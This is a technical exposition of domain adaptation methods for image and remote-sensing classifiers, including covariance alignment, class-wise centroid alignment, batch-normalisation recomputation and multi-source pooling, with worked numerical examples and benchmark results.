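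Suppose that two features each have variance 5 in both datasets, but their covariance is 4 in the source and −4 in the target. Normalising the features one by one cannot remove this difference. In the source, the variance is 9 along the diagonal on which both features rise together, and 1 along the diagonal on which one rises as the other falls. In the target, these two variances are swapped. Whitening divides the component along the first diagonal by 3, and recolouring multiplies the component along the second by 3. Each step leaves the other component unchanged. The point (3, 3) therefore moves to (1, 1), and (1, −1) moves to (3, −3). The matrix for the two steps combined has rows (5/3, −4/3) and (−4/3, 5/3).

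Hyperspectral data make the covariances hard to estimate. The 102 bands that the Pavia images share give a covariance with 5,253 distinct entries, compared with 10 for Landsat's four bands. Neighbouring bands nearly duplicate each other, so the variance in some directions is close to zero. This makes whitening unstable, because it divides by the square root of the variance. Sun and colleagues add the identity matrix to both covariances, which keeps the division stable but makes the match approximate. In *A modified correlation alignment algorithm*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2020) replaced the plain covariance with an estimator designed for small samples. On images of the Yellow River mouth from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-5, this raised accuracy over ordinary CORAL by 3.5 percentage points with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each pixel the label of the most similar training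 pixel. The gain was 2.3 points with a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary as far as possible from the training pixels on either side.

A better estimator does not help with a changed class mix, because the covariance of a whole scene depends on that too. For two classes with the same covariance Σ and shares π and 1 − π,

C = Σ + π(1 − π)ddᵀ.

In the one-band example, this gives a variance of 25 + 100 = 125 when the classes have equal shares and 25 + 36 = 61 when 90% of the pixels are dark. Matching the two variances would shrink the source's contrast by 30%, although neither class has changed.

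### Correcting each class separately

CORAL applies one transformation to all classes, but the Landsat maps had already shown that soil and planting dates shift each class differently. Ma, Crawford and colleagues (2018), in *Centroid and Covariance Alignment-Based Domain Adaptation for Unsupervised Classification*, therefore align the centroid and covariance of each class. Their method, CCCA, has no target labels to work with, so it uses predicted ones:

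1. Shift the data so that the overall means of source and target match. This is the coarse step.
2. Fit a classifier on the source and label every target pixel with it.
3. Compute the centroid and covariance of each class from the target pixels that received its label.
4. Transform each source class to match these statistics, refit the classifier and relabel the target.

Repeating the last two steps should improve the labels and the statistics together. For class k, the counterpart of the CORAL formula is

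x' = μ_kT + Σ_kT^(1/2) Σ_kS^(−1/2) (x − μ_kS),

where S and T again stand for source and target. Zhou and Shi (2022), in *Unsupervised domain adaptation based on deep adapted features alignment*, apply the same kind of correction, a matrix and a translation for each class, to features from a neural network.

UHMLE, the maximum likelihood method that gave the Landsat classes similar freedom, depended heavily on its starting point. CCCA has the same weakness because every step after step 2 relies on the predicted labels.

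### How wrong labels distort the statistics

Suppose a share ε of the target pixels labelled as class 1 belong to class 0 and are a random sample of it. The estimated centroid of class 1 is then μ₁ − εd, and the estimated covariance is Σ + ε(1 − ε)ddᵀ. In the one-band example, ε = 1/4 moves the estimated mean of the bright class from 60 to 55 and doubles its standard deviation from 5 to 10. Step 4 applies these values to the source, so the next classifier is trained on a bright class that overlaps the dark one. Real errors tend to lie near the boundary, so they distort the estimates less than a random sample would. Still, *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) notes that errors in the first labels can spread through all later rounds.

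The coarse step improves those first labels. Without it, a classifier would label every pixel in the haze example bright, leaving no pixels labeled dark from which to estimate a centroid. But the coarse step can make the first labels worse if the class mix differs between the scenes.

Spatial smoothing uses the fact that neighbouring pixels usually show the same land cover. Ma and colleagues add a spatial filter with a single parameter. Suppose there are two classes, and nine pixels from one field each have a 30% chance of a wrong label. If the errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 10% of the time. But errors are rarely independent. If a whole field's spectra have shifted because its crop is further along, all nine pixels may be wrong together, and smoothing won't correct them. Smoothing can also erase small objects such as isolated houses.

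More recent methods rely less on doubtful labels. Zhang and colleagues compute the entropy of each pixel's predicted class probabilities, −Σ p log p, and keep the pixel only if the entropy is at most half its maximum possible value. With two classes, the more likely one must have a probability of about 89% or more. Li and colleagues also penalise pixels whose entropy changed since the previous round. They then combine the centroid of the reliable pixels with one computed from all pixels.

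Confidence is unreliable once a class has moved far, though. The hazy dark pixels lie around 88, well beyond the source's bright centroid at 60, so LDA would classify them as bright with near certainty.

### Results on two pairs of Chinese scenes

Ma and colleagues reported that their method, CCCA, worked on images from Hyperion, the WorldView-2 satellite and the National Center for Airborne Laser Mapping. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) later reported less favourable results for CCCA in *Class-independent domain adaptation for hyperspectral image classification*. They tested it and other methods on two pairs of satellite images with four classes: vegetation, water, built-up land and farmland. One pair shows Honghu in May 2020 and May 2021, and the other shows Wen County in November and December 2019.

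| Method and what it aligns | Honghu, nearest neighbour | Honghu, SVM | Wen County, nearest neighbour | Wen County, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 40.7% | 64.1% | 90.0% |
| TCA: overall means, after a non-linear mapping | 71.6% | 77.5% | 60.4% | 75.4% |
| CORAL: overall covariance | 59.1% | 32.4% | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| JDA: overall means and class means | 80.9% | 84.0% | 71.1% | 76.6% |
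| CCCA: class centroids and covariances | 90.2% | 23.9% | 59.4% | 50.6% |
| CIDA: each class in its own projection | 90.5% | 85.0% | 89.6% | 90.1% |

On Honghu, CCCA raised the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier by 19 points but lowered that of the SVM by 17. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the SVM's starting labels, most of which were wrong. The SVM's accuracy kept falling over the rounds and ended at 23.9%, far below the 59% that labelling every pixel as water would have scored.

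Poor starting labels cannot be the whole explanation, because in Wen County the unadapted SVM classified 90.0% of pixels correctly and CCCA still reduced this to 50.6%. Yu and colleagues offer a second reason that fits this case better. The classes there overlap heavily, so pulling together the pixels predicted to be in one class also pulls in pixels from other classes, which makes the classes harder to separate. The test may also have put CCCA at a disadvantage, since their description mentions neither the coarse step nor the spatial filter.

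CORAL helped in only one of the four columns. CIDA, Yu and colleagues' own method, was the only one that never reduced accuracy. It aligns the means of one class at a time in a separate low-dimensional projection, combines the resulting class probabilities and smooths the labels before the next round. In Wen County it improved on the unadapted SVM by 0.1 points. Someone without target labels could not have known that this SVM needed almost no adaptation.

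### When two classes swap places

Even a perfect match of means and covariances does not guarantee that the right classes coincide. For example, a region might have equal areas of winter wheat and maize, observed in one near-infrared band. In May the wheat is green and bright, with a centroid at 60, while the maize fields are mostly bare soil, with a centroid at 40. By August the farmers have harvested the wheat and the maize is green, so wheat is at 40 and maize at 60. Each class has a standard deviation of 5 in both months.

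Both images have a mean of 50 and a variance of 125, so neither matching the means nor applying CORAL changes anything. The threshold from May mislabels 97.7% of the August pixels. CCCA would label the bright pixels wheat, obtain a centroid near 60 with roughly the expected spread, and leave the source almost unchanged. Since the unlabelled pixels have the same distribution in both months, no method that uses only their values can detect the swap. A few labelled fields or a crop calendar would reveal it.

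With several features, the classes can also be misaligned without being completely swapped. Multiplying the source features by C_T^(1/2) R C_S^(−1/2) gives them exactly the target covariance for any rotation or reflection R. CORAL sets R to the identity, but the covariances provide no evidence that this choice is correct.

Covariance alignment failed in *BhopalMLS* (2026), which used laser scans of cities rather than images. For two networks, CORAL made the feature covariances of two datasets agree almost perfectly. But the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over 11 classes, was 3.0 to 5.9 percentage points lower than for an identically trained classifier without alignment. The brain scans discussed later provide another test of CORAL.

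### Class centroids inside neural networks

Neural networks have since outperformed the older alignment methods. *Comparison of Domain Adaptation Methods for Hyperspectral Image Classification* (Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2025, submitted in 2022) tested eight methods. With Pavia's centre as the source and its university as the target, CORAL labelled 46.9% of pixels correctly, JDA 54.4% and the network TSTnet, which also aligns the relations between samples, 75.3%. On a second pair of scenes, Dioni and Loukia, they scored 43.0%, 56.3% and 63.3% respectively. The gap was wider for asphalt roads in the Pavia test, where TSTnet recognised 91.8% of the pixels, JDA 5.4% and CORAL 0.3%. This suggests that both older methods had aligned asphalt with some other class in the source.

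Current networks still use class centroids, but mainly to produce training labels. SHOT, a method from general image recognition, averages the target's features for each class, weighting every pixel by its predicted probability of belonging to that class. It then relabels each pixel by its closest centroid and trains the network on the new labels. SHOT requires only the trained network and the target images, so it can be used when the owner cannot share the source data. Li and colleagues compared SHOT with their own method, which adds the reliability checks described above and encourages similar pixels to receive the same label.

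| Source and target | No adaptation | SHOT | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavia University to Pavia Center | 72.1% | 66.8% | 81.8% |
| Houston 2018 to Houston 2013 | 67.5% | 57.2% | 78.7% |
| Shanghai to Hangzhou | 59.7% | 75.0% | 79.7% |

The unadapted network recognised 99.9% of water but only 14.7% of plants between Shanghai and Hangzhou, so the shift affected the classes very unequally. Class-wise correction raised accuracy on plants to 83.9% with SHOT and 87.9% with the newer method. But on Pavia, all four earlier class-wise methods scored below the unadapted network, and two of them reduced accuracy on meadow from 92.4% to under 1%.

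The newer method also depends on what the source contains. Only 22 of the 53,200 labelled pixels in the 2018 Houston image show water. Neither the unadapted network nor the method of Li and colleagues recognised any water in the 2013 image.

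## Recomputing statistics on the target: clouds, corrupted photographs and rice leaves

SHOT and the other class-wise methods need a predicted label for every target pixel before they can correct anything. Many image networks standardise their features at each stage with means and variances measured on the source. A simpler correction is to replace these statistics with values measured on unlabelled target images and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

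### How batch normalisation works

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel, and a layer may have hundreds of channels. Many networks follow each such layer with batch normalisation, which handles every channel separately:

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β.

Here x is one value in the channel, μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and the network learns γ and β. During training, the network computes μ and σ over every position in every image of the current batch, which has perhaps 32 or 64 images. It also stores averages of μ and σ for the whole source, and after training it uses these averages for every new image, whatever dataset the image comes from.

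Suppose that the target multiplies a channel by a positive gain a and adds b. With the stored values, the layer computes (ax + b − μ)/σ and passes the change on to the next layer. But the channel's mean in the target is aμ + b and its standard deviation is aσ. Standardising with these instead gives

(ax + b − aμ − b)/(aσ) = (x − μ)/σ,

which is the value the undisturbed image would have produced. In the earlier haze example, the clear image has a mean of 50 and an overall standard deviation of 11.2, so its two class centroids standardise to −0.89 and 0.89. Haze moves the centroids to 88 and 102, and the stored values turn these into 3.4 and 4.7. The hazy image's own mean of 95 and standard deviation of 7.8 give −0.89 and 0.89 again.

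Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, turned this into a method called adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN). AdaBN passes the target images through the network, records each channel's mean and variance, and uses them in place of the stored ones. In effect, this recentres and rescales the features at every layer that has batch normalisation.

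AdaBN almost completely removes a change that multiplies every pixel value in all target photographs by the same factor and adds the same constant. A first-layer filter computes a weighted sum of pixel values, so its output also changes by one factor and one constant, and the first normalisation cancels both. Later layers then receive what they would have received from the original picture, except near the image edges and where pixel values were clipped. If red and blue light change by different factors, however, no single factor describes the change in the output of a filter that mixes the two colours, and part of the change remains. AdaBN also leaves class-specific offsets in place, since it shifts every class by the same amount.

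Recomputing the statistics also leaves changed correlations between channels in place. CORAL would address them, but Li and colleagues point out that a batch usually contains fewer images than a layer has features. The covariance matrix is then singular, so whitening is impossible.

To check that the stored values differ between datasets, Li and colleagues took batches of 64 images from two collections with the same classes, Caltech-256 and Bing search results. A linear classifier given only the means and variances from one layer could identify the collection almost perfectly. Replacing these statistics with the target's raised accuracy only from 64.6% to 68.1% when the source was Bing and the target Caltech, and from 35.1% to 35.2% in the opposite direction. Evidently, two datasets can have quite different statistics even when this difference is not the main cause of the errors.

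### Clouds from three satellites

The gains were far larger in a test on satellite images. Li and colleagues trained a network to outline clouds on 635 images from the satellite GF2, then applied it to 324 images from GF1 and 113 from Tianhui. The three satellites' images differ in colour, texture and range of values. They scored the results by mean intersection over union, which is the area where the prediction and the truth agree divided by the area covered by either, calculated for each class and then averaged.

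With the stored statistics, the network scored 38.95% on GF1 and 14.54% on Tianhui. AdaBN raised these scores to 64.50% and 29.66%. It needed no cloud outlines from the new satellites, and it took little computation, which matters for images larger than 6,000 by 6,000 pixels.

A score of 29.66% is still poor. The satellites also differ in resolution, and new means and variances can't restore details that a coarser sensor never recorded. Without the score of a network trained on labelled Tianhui images, we can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from the shift and how much from the difficulty of the images.

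### Corrupted photographs

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to ImageNet-C in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. This benchmark adds artificial damage to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, using 15 types of damage at five strengths each. The types include noise, blur, fog, and changes in brightness and contrast. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, labels about 76% of the undamaged photographs correctly. With its stored statistics, its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 39.2%. Recomputing the statistics for each type and strength of damage raised this to 50.7%, recovering a little under a third of the loss.

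The benchmark's measure is the mean corruption error, which divides a network's error on each type of damage by AlexNet's and averages the results. Recomputing the statistics lowered it from 76.7% to 62.2%. Schneider and colleagues tried 25 networks, and recomputation improved every family of designs, typically by about 10 points on this measure.

They also asked how many images the estimate needs. With eight images at a time, the recomputed statistics were about as good as the stored ones, and most of the benefit had arrived by 32. For smaller batches they blended the two:

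mean used = (N × source mean + n × target mean)/(N + n),

and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of target images and N is the number of images that the source should count for. With N = 16, even a single target image lowered the mean corruption error to 71.4%. One image can help because each channel has many positions, and all of them enter its mean.

By the time of these experiments, in 2020, larger training sets were already reducing the benefit of recomputation. The study tested two versions of a ResNeXt-101 network, one trained only on ImageNet and one trained first on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. Recomputation lowered the first version's error from 66.6% to 56.7%, but the second version's error barely changed, from 51.7% to 51.6%. A larger network with the same Instagram training got worse, from 45.7% to 47.3%. Training on enough varied pictures apparently removes much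 of the displacement that AdaBN corrects.

### Photographs that differ naturally

Software applies the damage in ImageNet-C evenly to a whole set of images, which suits a correction that estimates one mean for all of them. Schneider and colleagues therefore also tested sets of real photographs, including ImageNet-V2, a second collection gathered in nearly the same way as ImageNet. Recomputing the statistics did not improve accuracy on ImageNet-V2, and with small batches it reduced accuracy. The channel means had not shifted systematically, so any accuracy a network loses on ImageNet-V2 must have another cause.

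On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong, the error stayed above 99%. On ObjectNet, a large set of object photographs, it fell only from 78.2% to 76.0%. The error fell more on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of the classes, from 63.8% to 59.9%.

A control experiment by Schneider and colleagues helps explain these differences. They shuffled ImageNet-C so that each batch contained many types and strengths of damage. Recomputing the statistics then reduced the error only slightly, from 61.1% to 60.9%. The pictures were as badly damaged as before, but those in a batch no longer shared an offset that one set of means could remove.

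### Small batches and transformers in 2026

Recomputed statistics have since become the starting point for a larger field, test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network using the unlabelled images it has to classify. The best-known method, TENT, also changes γ and β to make the network's predictions on each batch more confident. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compares 34 representative methods, 14 of which rely on batch normalisation.

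Small batches still cause problems, as re-estimating class signatures from unlabelled pixels did for Landsat. One solution is *CAMA* (2026), a method for networks trained on both images and text, which shrinks estimates that come from few images, much like the blend with N and n above. On corrupted images from the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy by 0.5 points with batches of 16 images and by 7.0 points with batches of 4.

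Another approach avoids batch statistics. In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) derive a fixed target point for each class from the trained classifier before any new image arrives. For each class, they synthesise a picture that the network assigns to it with high confidence, then use these pictures and the classifier's boundaries to place the points. The method moves the features of each reliable new image towards the point for its predicted class, and restores the original network if predictions begin to concentrate on a few classes. With one image at a time, a ResNet-50 reached an average accuracy of 49.6% on ImageNet-C, against 24.1% with TENT. Under fog, it reached 59.0%, against 1.5% with TENT. Some other recent methods collapsed in up to two thirds of a hundred runs of the fog test.

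Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and usually apply layer normalisation, which standardises the features of each patch with that patch's own mean and variance. They therefore store no source statistics to replace. *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2026) notes that methods that work through batch normalisation don't extend directly to transformers. *Tempora* (2026), which compares adaptation methods under time limits, left AdaBN out of its transformer tests for this reason.

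Recentring is still possible at the last step, just before the linear classifier. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) keeps a running mean of the target's final features and subtracts it from each new feature vector. It does not need the source mean, because theory predicts that this is close to zero in a fully trained network with balanced classes. The paper tests the method on ViT-Base, a transformer, using 512 pictures for each type of damage.

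| Damage in ImageNet-C | Accuracy without adaptation | Accuracy after recentring |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 32.6% | 58.2% |
| Fog | 65.8% | 71.2% |
| Glass blur | 35.3% | 37.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 57.0% | 57.7% |
| Brightness | 77.9% | 78.3% |
| Average of all 15 types | 55.6% | 59.2% |

Changed contrast alone accounted for nearly half of the total gain. The gains outside ImageNet-C were small, at 1.1 points on ImageNet-R and 1.8 on a set of sketches.

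Murphy and colleagues also split the displacement under Gaussian noise into a common offset, an offset for each class and a remainder for each image. They measured the cosine between the features of a clean picture and those of its noisy version, which is 1 when they point the same way. The cosine averaged −0.44 before any offset was removed. Removing the common offset raised it to 0.51, and removing the class offsets too raised it only to 0.64, so most of the displacement was common to all classes. Yet recentring added just 0.7 points of accuracy under this noise, so the common offset must have lain largely in directions that the classifier hardly uses, which means that an offset can be large and easy to remove and still may have little to do with the errors.

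Jung, Kim and Lee (2026), in *MixTTA*, address the correlations that AdaBN does not adjust. They found that noise changes the covariances between a transformer's channels, most strongly in the early layers, so they let each normalisation layer mix channels slightly as well as rescale them. Adding this to TENT raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.2% to 55.2%. The gain was smaller with DeYO, a stronger recent method, where accuracy rose from 63.8% to 65.6%.

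### When only the class mix changes

Every version of recentring assumes that a change in the mean reflects a change in the images. When the mean changes for another reason, the correction does harm. In the one-band example, with class centroids at 40 and 60, only the class mix had changed, and matching the means lowered accuracy from 97.7% to 69%.

Recentring has the same effect. With 90% of the pixels dark, the target's mean is 42, so recentring adds 8 to every pixel. This puts the dark centroid at 48, only 0.4 standard deviations below the threshold of 50. Smaller changes in the proportion of dark pixels do less damage.

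| Dark share of the target | Target mean | Added by recentring | Dark pixels misclassified | Accuracy after recentring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 60% | 48 | 2 | 5.5% | 96.4% |
| 70% | 46 | 4 | 11.5% | 91.9% |
| 80% | 44 | 6 | 21.2% | 83.0% |
| 90% | 42 | 8 | 34.5% | 69.0% |

Without recentring, accuracy would be 97.7% in every row. This mistaken correction lowers accuracy by 29 points, compared with 15 points for a real offset of 8 when the classes were equally common. The target mean always lies nearer to the centroid of the more common class, so recentring pushes that class towards the boundary and causes errors in the class that contains most of the pixels.

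If the dark share is π, the dark centroid ends up Δ(1 − π) standard deviations from the threshold, where Δ is 4 in this example. Well-separated classes thus tolerate a larger change in mix. When all the pixels are dark, the centroid lands on the threshold and the classifier mislabels half the pixels, however far apart the classes were. Hwang and colleagues describe the same danger for images that arrive sorted by class. Even a large batch may then contain almost only one class, so its statistics reflect that class instead of the shift.

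AdaBN also divides by the target's standard deviation, which is 7.8, compared with 11.2 for the source. This changes no labels here, because the threshold equals the source mean and so standardises to zero. But a later layer trained on class centroids at −0.89 and 0.89 now receives them at −0.26 and 2.3. A deep network repeats such a distortion at each normalisation layer.

With many classes the effect can be much milder. Murphy and colleagues estimated the mean from 50 pictures of a single ImageNet class, and accuracy on the other 999 classes still rose by more than 3 points. A likely explanation is the angle between centroids. If two centroids are symmetric about the origin, they point in opposite directions, so subtracting one lowers the score of its own class and raises that of the other. A thousand centroids spread evenly around the origin are almost at right angles to each other, so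 subtracting one barely affects the scores of the other classes. It does lower the score of its own class, but Murphy and colleagues left that class out of the test.

A change in mix can also hide a real offset. Suppose the target is brighter by 8 and 90% of its images are dark. Its centroids are at 48 and 68, and its mean is 0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 68 = 50, the same as in the source, so recentring changes nothing and accuracy stays at 69.0%.

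*RLSbench* (2023) tests adaptation methods on targets whose class mix has changed. Popular methods, including recomputing batch statistics, often helped when the mix was stable but did worse than the unadapted classifier when it changed severely. Two additions restored their advantage. One samples the source evenly by class and the target evenly by predicted class. The other reweights the final classifier by an estimate of the target's class mix.

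In the one-band example, sampling evenly by predicted class works well if brightness has not changed. The predictions are nearly all correct, so the mean of the resampled target is about 49.3 and recentring adds 0.7 instead of 8. Accuracy after recentring is then 97.0%. Like CCCA, however, this remedy depends on the first labels, and it helps less if the target is also brighter by 8. The source threshold then labels a third of the dark pixels as bright, and the resampled mean is about 51. Recentring subtracts 1 when it should subtract 8, so accuracy rises only from 69% to about 76%.

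In *Low Saturation Confidence Distribution-based Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), Liang, Cao and colleagues recompute the batch statistics on satellite scenes but then also adjust γ and β, using objectives that give extra weight to classes the network predicts with little confidence. With a ResNet-50, this beat earlier methods by an average of 5.0 points across six pairs of source and target.

Classes missing from the source are harder still. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, mixed damaged CIFAR-10 pictures with an equal number of damaged photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. TENT raised accuracy on the known classes from 81.7% to 85.3%, but the AUROC for using the network's confidence to tell known pictures from unknown ones fell from 77.9% to 70.0%.

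### Rice leaves in Bangladesh

*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (Paul, 2026) tests AdaBN on three collections of photographs, 5,419 in total, that differ in appearance and class mix. RiceLeafBD contains studio photographs of leaves against a white background, while Dhan-Shomadhan and a collection from the Bangladesh Rice Research Institute (BRRI) contain field photographs. Each collection serves as the source for each of the other two, giving six ordered pairs. Paul trained three convolutional networks, ResNet50, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV2.

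The measure was macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision (the share of images given the class's label that belong to the class) and its recall (the share of images in the class that are given its label).

Mean macro-F1 was 0.719 when training and test images came from the same collection and 0.436 when they came from different ones. Paul compared only the classes that both collections contain, which meant two classes for four of the six pairs and three for the other two. In a balanced test set, random guessing scores 0.5 with two classes and 0.33 with three, which averages 0.44 over the six pairs. The transferred networks therefore did about as well as guessing. The field collections were part of the problem, since networks trained and tested within either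 one scored only 0.62 to 0.64. The design of the networks was not the main cause, since a linear probe on DINOv2, a transformer without batch normalisation, fell almost as far, from 0.721 to 0.451.

| Network | Mean change in macro-F1 with AdaBN | Pairs improved |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | −0.119 | 0 of 6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | −0.060 | 2 of 6 |
| MobileNetV2 | +0.013 | 3 of 6 |

Paul attributes the harm to differences in class mix. For each pair and network, Paul compared AdaBN's effect with the total variation distance between the two class mixes (half the sum of the absolute differences in class shares). Harm tended to be greater where the mixes differed more (Spearman rank correlation 0.621, p = 0.009). Paul had weighted the training loss to make up for unequal class sizes, but such weights do not protect against this problem because batch normalisation counts every image equally when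 it computes its means.

The explanation fits the one-band example, but the evidence for it is thin. The correlation rests on 18 points, from three networks on each of six pairs. The networks share the same class mixes, and the distance is the same in both directions, so the points may contain little more than three distinct differences in mix. The p-value treats them as 18 independent observations. Paul also notes that the networks with more normalisation layers degraded more, but three networks that differ in many other ways cannot establish that.

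Backgrounds may also have contributed. Batch normalisation averages over every position in a picture, so a white studio background and a muddy field give different channel means even if the leaves are identical. Replacing one set of means with the other then shifts the leaf features even when the leaves themselves do not differ. In a separate experiment, Paul blacked out everything except the leaf before training and testing. One segmentation method raised macro-F1 by 0.066 on average (p = 0.062) and another by 0.040 (p = 0.32), which is only weak evidence that the background has an effect. Paul did not combine AdaBN with these masked images.

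### Augmentation

Augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the source images, for example with random rotations, brightness and colours, so that the classifier has to work across a range of conditions. Unlike recomputing statistics, it does not use the target images, so it cannot treat a change in class mix as a change in light.

Random brightness changes that add the same amount, with variance τ², to every band leave the LDA centroids in place and change the covariance from Σ to Σ + τ²uuᵀ, where u is a vector of ones. Because w = Σ⁻¹d, the classifier then gives less weight to overall brightness. In the earlier two-band example, LDA subtracts 0.8 times the second band from the first. With random changes of standard deviation 8, it subtracts 0.94 times the second band, so a change common to both bands cancels almost entirely. If the target is brighter by 8 in both bands, this reduces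 the error for the dark class from 0.26% to 0.10%, but the error on the source rises slightly, from 0.04% to 0.06%.

Augmentation of this kind does not help when there is only one band, because the threshold stays at 50 and a brighter target still crosses it. It can help only if some combination of features separates the classes regardless of the light.

On the rice leaves, what Paul calls strong augmentation raised mean macro-F1 across collections from 0.436 to 0.506. It helped in 15 of the 18 combinations of collection pair and network (p < 0.001), the most consistent gain in the study. However, one combination, from BRRI to RiceLeafBD, gained 0.41, which was about a third of the total gain. Paul also lists the same flips, rotations and colour changes for the baseline, so it is unclear what made the augmentation strong.

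Evidence from ImageNet-C is firmer and suggests that augmentation and recomputed statistics complement each other. In tests by Schneider and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 39.2% of the damaged pictures correctly, and one trained with two heavy forms of augmentation, DeepAugment and AugMix, labelled 58.1% correctly. Recomputing the augmented network's statistics raised its accuracy to 64.5%.

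Paul also tried adding variety with real images by training on two of the rice collections and testing on the third. This did not recover the lost performance, and Paul did not investigate why.

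## Training on several sources at once: land cover in Laos and mammograms

A short calculation suggests one reason Paul's networks did no better on a third rice collection after training on two. Mixed-source training fits one classifier on labelled images pooled from several datasets. This makes the classifier less sensitive to differences between those datasets, but a new dataset may differ from them in some other way.

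### What pooling does to a linear classifier

Suppose that source B has the same classes as source A in the same proportions, and that a common offset δ separates the two. B supplies a share p of the training images and A supplies the rest. The members of a class now gather around two points, μ and μ + δ, so the pooled centroid of the class is μ + pδ. Both classes move by pδ, which leaves the class direction d as it was. The covariance within each class grows to

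Σ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ.

Random brightness changes had an effect of the same form, τ²uuᵀ, but here real images determine the direction. When this matrix replaces Σ in w = Σ⁻¹d, the Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after such an addition, leads to

wᵀδ = dᵀΣ⁻¹δ / (1 + p(1 − p)δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The numerator is how strongly a classifier trained on A alone responds to the offset. Pooling divides this response by a number that grows with the square of the offset and is largest when both sources contribute equally.

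In a simple example, two uncorrelated features each have a standard deviation of 1, so Σ = I. In A, class 0 is centred at (0, 0) and class 1 at (3, 3). In B, the first feature is higher by 4, so the centroids are at (4, 0) and (7, 3). LDA trained on A weights both features equally and classifies 98.3% of A correctly, but only 62.0% of B, where it mislabels three quarters of class 0. In an even mix of A and B, the variance of the first feature within each class rises from 1 to 5, so training on the mix changes the weights from (3, 3) to (0.6, 3). The response to the offset falls from 12 to 2.4, while the response to the class difference falls only from 18 to 10.8. Accuracy is then 95.0% on both sources.

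| Share of training images from B | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B, offset (4, 0) | Unseen source, offset (8, 0) | Unseen source, offset (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.3% | 62.0% | 50.0% | 62.0% |
| 10% | 97.3% | 86.1% | 58.9% | 52.8% |
| 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 86.0% | 51.9% |

The last two columns give the accuracy on sources that supplied no training images. Pooling improves accuracy if the new source is offset in the same direction as B, even at twice the distance. If the offset is in the second feature, pooling lowers accuracy because the classifier now relies on that feature. Pooling therefore protects against offsets like those in the training data, but it lowers accuracy on A by a few points and makes the classifier more vulnerable to other offsets.

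Adding the source at (0, 4) to the training set, with equal shares for all three sources, doesn't solve the problem. Both features now vary between sources, so LDA weights them equally again. Accuracy is 94.0% on the two displaced sources but drops to 79.7% on A. With only two features, no combination separates the classes and is free of both offsets. Images with hundreds of features can have such a combination if some of the class difference lies outside the directions in which the sources vary.

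### Signatures from several years in Laos

In *Spectral Signature Generalization and Expansion*, Laborte, Maunahan and Hijmans (2010) tested pooling Landsat signatures across years in mountainous northern Laos. Farmers there usually cut the vegetation on a plot in January or February, burn it in March or April, and later leave the land fallow. The researchers used 15 Landsat images from 2003 to 2006 and four classes: forest with old fallow, shrubs and grass, farmland, and bare or built-up land. They measured accuracy with kappa, the agreement beyond chance divided by the greatest possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect map.

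When Laborte and colleagues classified each image with its own signatures, kappa ranged from 0.49 to 0.83, with a median of 0.64. They then applied the signatures from one image to an image from the same season of another year. Average kappa fell by 30% for images from January to March and by 60% for those from November and December. Given the averages for single images, these are drops from about 0.63 to 0.44 and from about 0.70 to 0.28. Some kappas were below 0.2.

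In both seasons, signatures pooled over several years did significantly better on a year left out of the pool and never produced such low values. They still did worse than signatures from the target image itself. On the images that supplied them, pooled signatures were about as accurate as single-image ones, and their kappas varied by over a third less.

Pooling several early images from a single year did not significantly improve accuracy on other years, and it lowered accuracy on the pooled images themselves by 19%. Variety between years therefore seems to matter more than the number of images, but the pools from several years also contained more training sites, and no comparison used pools of equal size.

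These losses and gains are unlikely to come mainly from an offset common to all classes, because Laborte and colleagues had already converted the images to reflectance and matched them to a reference image using pixels that had not changed. The remaining differences probably included class-specific offsets, since the state of a cleared or fallow plot depends on the year as well as the season. Their classifier fitted a separate covariance for each class, so pooling could widen the fitted distribution of a class that varied greatly between years without widening that of a stable class.

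They also tried stacking an early and a late image from the same year, which doubles the number of bands. This raised average kappa to 0.73 in the year that supplied the signatures, but average accuracy in another year was less than half as high. More bands help separate the classes but also add directions in which two years can differ. Pooling the stacked images over several years again improved the results significantly.

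### When each class comes from a different source

The calculation for sources A and B assumed that both had the same class mix. If B supplies a share p₀ of class 0 and a share p₁ of class 1, the vector between the pooled centroids is

d + (p₁ − p₀)δ.

The offset is now part of the apparent difference between classes. In the extreme case, all of class 0 comes from A and all of class 1 from B. The apparent difference is then d + δ, while the covariance stays at Σ because neither class contains both sources. The training data then provides no way to separate the difference between classes from the difference between sources.

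In the two-feature example, the apparent class difference becomes (7, 3). The classifier is over 99.9% accurate on test data composed like its training data, but only 77.6% accurate on either source when both classes occur there. It labels 45% of class 1 in A as class 0, and 45% of class 0 in B as class 1. If the offset is (8, 0) instead, accuracy on either source is 51%, close to guessing, even though the classifier looks perfect on held-out images from its training mixture.

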